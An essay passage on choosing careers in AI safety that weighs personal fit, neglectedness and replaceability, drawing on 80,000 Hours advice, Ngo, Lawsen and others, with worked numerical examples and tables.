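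Unlike Ruth, who can't make a deal with Omar for both to refuse the job, rival companies or governments can agree to stop on condition that the others do, and can check that everyone complies. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that someone else might build it anyway. He adds that the solution, in principle, is to coordinate and enforce a rule that nobody builds it until people understand much better how to make it safe. Until then, he doesn't think Anthropic should simply shut down on its own. Anyone who justifies building superintelligence on the grounds that others might should therefore support a workable agreement, since it would remove that justification.

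In an interview with Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, strongly rejected the common view that AI companies would all like to slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, some rivals would go ahead regardless, which makes the prediction behind the excuse more accurate and an agreement harder to reach.

### The same discount for good and for harm

Suppose a job does 4 units of good and 10 units of harm, and three quarters of each would happen without the person who takes it. That leaves 1 unit of good and 2.5 of harm, so the job is still harmful. If she discounts only the harm, she compares 4 units of good with 2.5 of harm and decides the job is worth taking. Applying the same discount to both makes the job matter less but cannot turn a harmful job into a good one.

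Ruth can consistently discount the good and the harm by different amounts, though, as long as she asks in both cases what would happen if she didn't take the job. If the safety team has a fixed number of posts and a strong runner-up, most of the good she would do there would happen without her. But if the company hires every capable engineer it can find to train models, little of the harm she would do in that job would happen without her. On these assumptions, she should discount the good more than the harm, which is the opposite of what the excuse implies.

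The two discounts are hardest to separate when the same work does both good and harm. Nanda says that safety work that doesn't make models any more capable is probably bad, because the aim is to get models to do what people want. He thinks researchers should ask whether their work advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general. If he is right that companies often fail to do even profitable things, some of the acceleration from safety work wouldn't have happened without the researcher either, even though it benefits the company commercially.

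There are also moral reasons to discount harm less than good. Many moral theories forbid doing harm even if someone else would certainly do it otherwise. 80,000 Hours gives the example that it would be wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman were about to kill him anyway. Nobody has a similar duty to take every job in which they would do good. 80,000 Hours adds that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to do the same.

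This rule applies less clearly to an engineer who adds slightly to the risk of a catastrophe. In the first version of its review, 80,000 Hours said it was very unsure, partly because a leading AI company might also prevent a catastrophe, and many value systems treat failing to prevent one as about as bad as causing one. A commenter compared such jobs to joining the Manhattan Project after a physicist had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 10 percent. Someone who agrees with that comparison would turn down the training job even if Omar were certain to take it, but could still accept the safety job if it does enough good after the discount.

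## How much the two questions weigh beside personal fit

Suppose Ruth has three offers in AI safety, all for jobs she considers harmless. She would be best at the first, the second is in an area that hardly anyone works on, and the third is from an employer that has found nobody else it wants to hire. Many advisers would tell her to take the first. Richard Ngo wrote in *AGI safety career advice* (2023) that the difference between a great and a mediocre fit "swamps other differences" in impact between most pairs of AI safety jobs.

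This claim applies only to choosing between jobs within AI safety, because Ngo assumes his readers already agree that the field is the best thing to work on. In his advice on governance, he also says one plan could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another. If so, a brilliant researcher on a poor plan may achieve less than an ordinary one on a good plan. Choosing good plans may be part of what Ngo means by a great fit, but a junior employee often has to work on somebody else's plan.

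Ngo also describes a friend who has had four jobs at four leading alignment research organisations. None of the jobs existed until she wrote to the organisations and suggested they hire someone with her skills. The story shows that people needn't limit themselves to advertised vacancies. It doesn't show that replaceability is unimportant, because she had no runner-up and so was about as hard to replace as an employee can be. Ngo explains such openings by saying that nobody has got around to the work yet, which is a form of neglectedness. We don't know how many people have written similar letters and heard nothing back.

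### Turning down a job because someone else would do it

Turning down a role because you think you'll be replaceable is one of the ten mistakes discussed in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make* (2023). Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, thinks the example of British medical schools misleads people. Medical schools choose students at 18, years before they treat anyone, whereas an employer can test applicants on the work itself just before they start. Some jobs also need many skills whose effects multiply, so a perfect fit can be far better than a good one.

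Lawsen puts more weight on what happens to the runner-up. Someone who nearly got a job in AI safety probably cares about AI safety and will do something else useful. He therefore advises people to apply for the jobs where they would do the most good and take the best one they are offered. Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, added that applicants know little about their competitors, while hiring managers can see the whole pool. If everyone applies widely, the managers can choose, and applicants don't have to guess who else might want the job.

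The second argument is stronger, since the expected gap between the top two candidates is often small, but it depends on the runner-up finding other useful work. Lawsen limits his advice to jobs whose other top candidates share the applicant's aims. He also makes an exception for someone with two offers that seem equally good for her and for the world. She can ask both employers how close the next candidate was. Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that she should choose an employer that has searched for nine months without finding anyone else good enough over one that has three other strong candidates.

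80,000 Hours still gives similar advice in 2026. Its career guide article *How to get good at something useful* says that if readers have several promising options and can't tell which is better overall, they should pick the one that will suit them best. The article treats fit as a multiplier on a job's average impact, so a high-impact job that someone would do badly is a poor choice.

### What people can know before they choose

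The same chapter contains the best argument against relying on fit, which is that fit is hard to predict. Even the best hiring methods correlate only about 0.4 with performance, and the studies behind this figure cover just the first couple of years in a job. A headhunting firm that had placed 20,000 people found that around 40 percent of its senior hires left within 18 months. In another study, star investment analysts tended to fall in the rankings after moving to a new firm, which suggests their success partly depended on their old colleagues. 80,000 Hours concludes that if employers struggle to predict who will do well, an individual probably can't do much better.

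Choosing by fit is still reasonable if people test their fit instead of guessing it, and the chapter recommends starting with the quickest tests. A reader might spend a few hours reading about the work, talk to people who do it, and try a project of one to four weeks before committing to an internship or degree. Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that people could test their fit for biosecurity in one weekend by spending ten hours writing a report on part of the field, then asking people who know the subject whether the report makes sense.

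Crowding is easier to observe than personal fit, at least in part. A student can see that some research fellowships get thousands of applications for fewer than 30 places. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which were "not hurting for students". These facts don't show how many of a student's competitors an employer would accept, but they take much less time to find out than whether she will be a good researcher in five years.

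One technical researcher nearly turned down a job running a university AI safety group. A year later, in October 2025, the researcher called it at least ten times as good as the alternative, and said others should consider similar jobs because so many people were seeking research posts. The researcher had discovered a talent for running organisations only by taking the job. Crowding in research was a good reason to consider other work, but it couldn't have shown who would be good at it. Two readers doubted that jobs like this one were any less competitive and asked for figures.

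Ignoring crowding can do harm when a person gives up something valuable to change jobs. Suppose Alice, the software engineer who gives away $18,000 a year, gets a research job in which her work is worth $100,000 a year and the runner-up's would have been worth $95,000. If the runner-up leaves the field and does nothing else useful, Alice adds $5,000 but stops giving $18,000, so the world is $13,000 a year worse off even though she is excellent at the job. If the runner-up finds other work worth more than $13,000 a year, her move does some good overall.

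### Testing the two claims with numbers

Suppose Ruth's options differ tenfold in fit, threefold in neglectedness and twofold in replaceability. The three factors multiply, so we compare their base-10 logarithms, which are 1, about 0.48 and about 0.30. If the factors vary independently, each contributes to the overall spread in proportion to the square of its logarithm. The squares are 1, 0.23 and 0.09, so fit accounts for 76 percent of the total, neglectedness for 17 percent and replaceability for 7 percent.

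The ranking depends entirely on the ranges. If fit varies twofold and replaceability tenfold, replaceability accounts for 76 percent and fit for 7 percent. The table also covers the case where Ruth can't observe the factors perfectly. If her forecast of fit has a correlation of 0.4 with the truth on the logarithmic scale, she should shrink the differences she expects, so that a tenfold range becomes about 2.5-fold. The last two columns show how often she would pick the better of two options drawn at random from lognormal distributions with these spreads.

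| Case | Fit | Neglectedness | Replaceability | Right choice using fit alone | Right choice using all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, threefold and twofold ranges, all known exactly | 76% | 17% | 7% | 84% | 100% |
| Twofold, threefold and tenfold ranges, all known exactly | 7% | 17% | 76% | 58% | 100% |
| First set of ranges, with a correlation of 0.4 for fit | 33% | 48% | 19% | 61% | 71% |
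| The same, with 0.7 for neglectedness and 0.4 for replaceability | 56% | 39% | 5% | 61% | 65% |

In the first case, Ngo's advice works well. Ruth could ignore the other two factors and still choose correctly about five times out of six. But those two factors together can make a sixfold difference, so a job she would do four times as well could still be the worse choice.

The third case favours the critics. Fit varies as much as before, but Ruth can't see most of the variation. If she knew neglectedness and replaceability exactly, she would do better to ignore fit and use only those two factors, which would give her the right choice 66 percent of the time. When she has to estimate all three, as in the last row, adding neglectedness and replaceability improves her choices by only four percentage points, which is still worth an afternoon's research but probably not months of worry.

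None of these cases compares AI safety with a much less pressing problem. If one more person can do a hundred times as much good on one problem as on another, and personal fit varies tenfold, the difference between the problems accounts for 80 percent of the spread and fit for 20 percent. The writer who urged early-career people to try technical safety research later withdrew that conclusion, but still tells them to start with the most important work unless they have good reason to think differences in fit outweigh differences in importance.

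Another writer in effective altruism disagrees, and would rather see someone become world-class at a job of little importance than be an adequate safety researcher. Who is right depends on how easily people can turn success in one field into influence in another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model who used her social media following to promote nuclear energy after experts told her it was necessary for tackling climate change. Her case shows that this can happen, but to judge how often it does, we would also need to know how many successful models try something similar and are ignored.

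### Four people with different options

A factor matters to a decision only if it differs between the options. If every job Ruth is considering has an equally strong runner-up, replaceability can't help her choose among them, however large the discount. The next table gives rough ranges for four people. The ranges are guesses based on the evidence about performance, headcounts and hiring, and the figures for fit include only differences a person could plausibly predict.

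| Person | Fit | Neglectedness | Replaceability | Fit's share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | twofold | twofold | 1.5-fold | 43% |
| Mid-career engineer | twofold | threefold | fivefold | 11% |
| Senior manager | threefold | twofold | 1.5-fold | 65% |
| Founder | threefold | tenfold | twofold | 17% |

A student has little evidence about neglectedness, replaceability or her own fit. Her grades are a weak guide to research ability, and the field may look very different by the time she graduates. Most junior research posts have a good runner-up, so her options don't differ much in replaceability. But her true fit could easily vary more than twofold, so she gains more from testing it than from comparing how many people work in each area. *AGI safety career advice* recommends work with fast feedback, and says the main priority for someone with little research experience is to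 find the best possible mentor, who may work outside AI safety.

Lawsen often met students who spent much of their energy running a student group they disliked. They were excelling in computer science or mathematics, and some had published papers. He told 80,000 Hours that such a student would probably do more good by getting really good at AI than by running an introductory course for five people.

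The mid-career engineer has a long record, and someone who is good at one engineering job is usually good at similar ones, so her options may not differ much in fit. They can differ much more in replaceability. In the earlier example of 100 applicants whose ability follows an exponential distribution, the successful applicant adds only about a fifth of the work she does, whereas she would add all of it in a post that would otherwise stay empty. If the engineer is comparing both kinds of job, she should find out about the other candidates before considering which job suits her slightly better.

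For a senior manager, many suitable posts are hard to fill, so replaceability differs less between them and fit matters more. A manager's record also gives some evidence of fit, although the headhunting firm's figures are a reason for caution. Growth in the field may even make a manager more valuable. Lawsen pointed out to 80,000 Hours that experienced people can direct the newcomers who arrive later, so a less neglected field can give a mentor or research lead more to do.

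The nearest thing a founder has to a runner-up is another group that would start the same project soon afterwards, so replaceability and neglectedness are hard to separate. Founders' results vary far more than threefold, but most of the variation is hard to predict. Headcounts differ about tenfold between specialisms such as interpretability and control. Neglectedness would therefore be the largest factor if returns are logarithmic and the specialisms are equally valuable. If the larger specialism should have more people, the smaller one's advantage shrinks and a founder's fit matters more.

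### Counting the same advantage twice

Fit and replaceability overlap, but how much depends on whom a person compares herself with. The current 80,000 Hours guide defines fit relative to the typical person in the field. An older 80,000 Hours article used the average of the other people likely to take the job. Neither definition compares her with the runner-up, so she can be an excellent fit for a job and still be easy to replace.

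When a person really is better than the runner-up, that advantage raises her counterfactual impact proportionally more than it raises her performance. Suppose Ruth's work would be worth 50 in one job and 100 in another. Both employers would certainly hire the runner-up if she declined, and each runner-up's work would be worth 50 in the job and 25 elsewhere. Before subtracting what she gives up at the hospital, Ruth adds 25 in the first job and 75 in the second, which is three times as much for work worth twice as much.

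80,000 Hours makes the same point with the example of someone who expects to be average in one option and in the top 30 percent in another. If people in the top 30 percent produce twice as much as average, the second option can be better even when the first is up to twice as valuable for an average worker. Lower replaceability strengthens the case for the second option. Ruth can adjust for this, but only once. If she starts with the threefold difference, which already allows for the runner-up, and then adds 50 percent because she is hard to replace, she will overestimate the second job's advantage as 4.5-fold.

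Neglectedness is even easier to count twice. If Ruth chose AI safety partly because so few people worked on it, she has already credited every job in the field for that and can't use it again to favour one safety job over another. She can still consider whether one specialism has fewer people than the rest. She can also go wrong by treating the number of applicants as evidence about both questions. A specialism with 11 staff may attract 300 applications for one post, in which case the problem is still neglected but she may be easy to replace in the job.

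### What the advice does to people's confidence

After 80,000 Hours' 2015 apology, a coach who had worked with about a dozen leaders in effective altruism found that the idea of replaceability still troubled clients, who asked themselves whether anyone in the world might be better at their job and, if so, whether they were doing harm by keeping it. The coach believed this worry was a main cause of impostor syndrome and indecision in the movement and could wear people down even after years in a role.

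Somebody in the world is almost always better, but an employer can hire only people it can find who want the job, so the clients were asking the wrong question. The coach suggested asking whether comparable people are interested in the role, whether the employer chose you after a search, how costly a longer search would be, and whether the post would exist without you. These questions are still about replaceability, so the coach mainly objects to imagining an ideal replacement instead of looking for a real one.

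Rodriguez described a related problem on the podcast. For six or seven years, she never stayed in a job for more than 12 months. She assumed her work couldn't have much impact because she was the one doing it, so any new opportunity looked better. Her account and the coach's are plausible, but they can't show how common the problem is. People who hire a coach or discuss their mistakes on a podcast aren't a random sample, and neither account separates the effect of thinking about replaceability from that of low confidence people already had.

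Self-doubt can also lead someone to the wrong answer even when their method is correct. In the earlier example where the nonprofit would certainly hire Daniel if Ruth declined, and his work elsewhere is worth 50, the net effect of Ruth accepting is 30. If she values her work in the new job at 50 instead of 100 but judges everything else correctly, she gets −20 and turns the job down. Putting fit first wouldn't protect her from this mistake, since it relies even more on her estimate of her own ability.

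Some people avoid finding out how good they are. Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that as a teenager he prepared less for exams than his classmates, which let him believe he could have done astonishingly well if he had tried. He sees the same habit in would-be writers who write drafts but rarely publish them. Nobody can tell them to try something else, but they can spend two years without learning whether they write well.

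In *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, Michael and Akash suggest that people looking for work send about 20 applications a year, and that people who think they probably don't want a new job send about five. Applying can teach people about their fit without requiring them to decide first that they are better than everyone else. But rejections can hurt people who already doubt themselves, and employers may turn them down for reasons that have little to do with their ability.

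*The career and the community* objects to describing effective altruism as doing the most good rather than lots of good, because people who measure themselves against perfection are likely to be unhappy. It says personal fit plays a huge role in a career, but it also asks how much worse a leading funder's sixth-best applicant is than its fifth, and whether the fifth might do more good spreading the movement's ideas at a leading think tank. Someone with both options can ask these questions without doubting her ability, because she may be excellent at either job.
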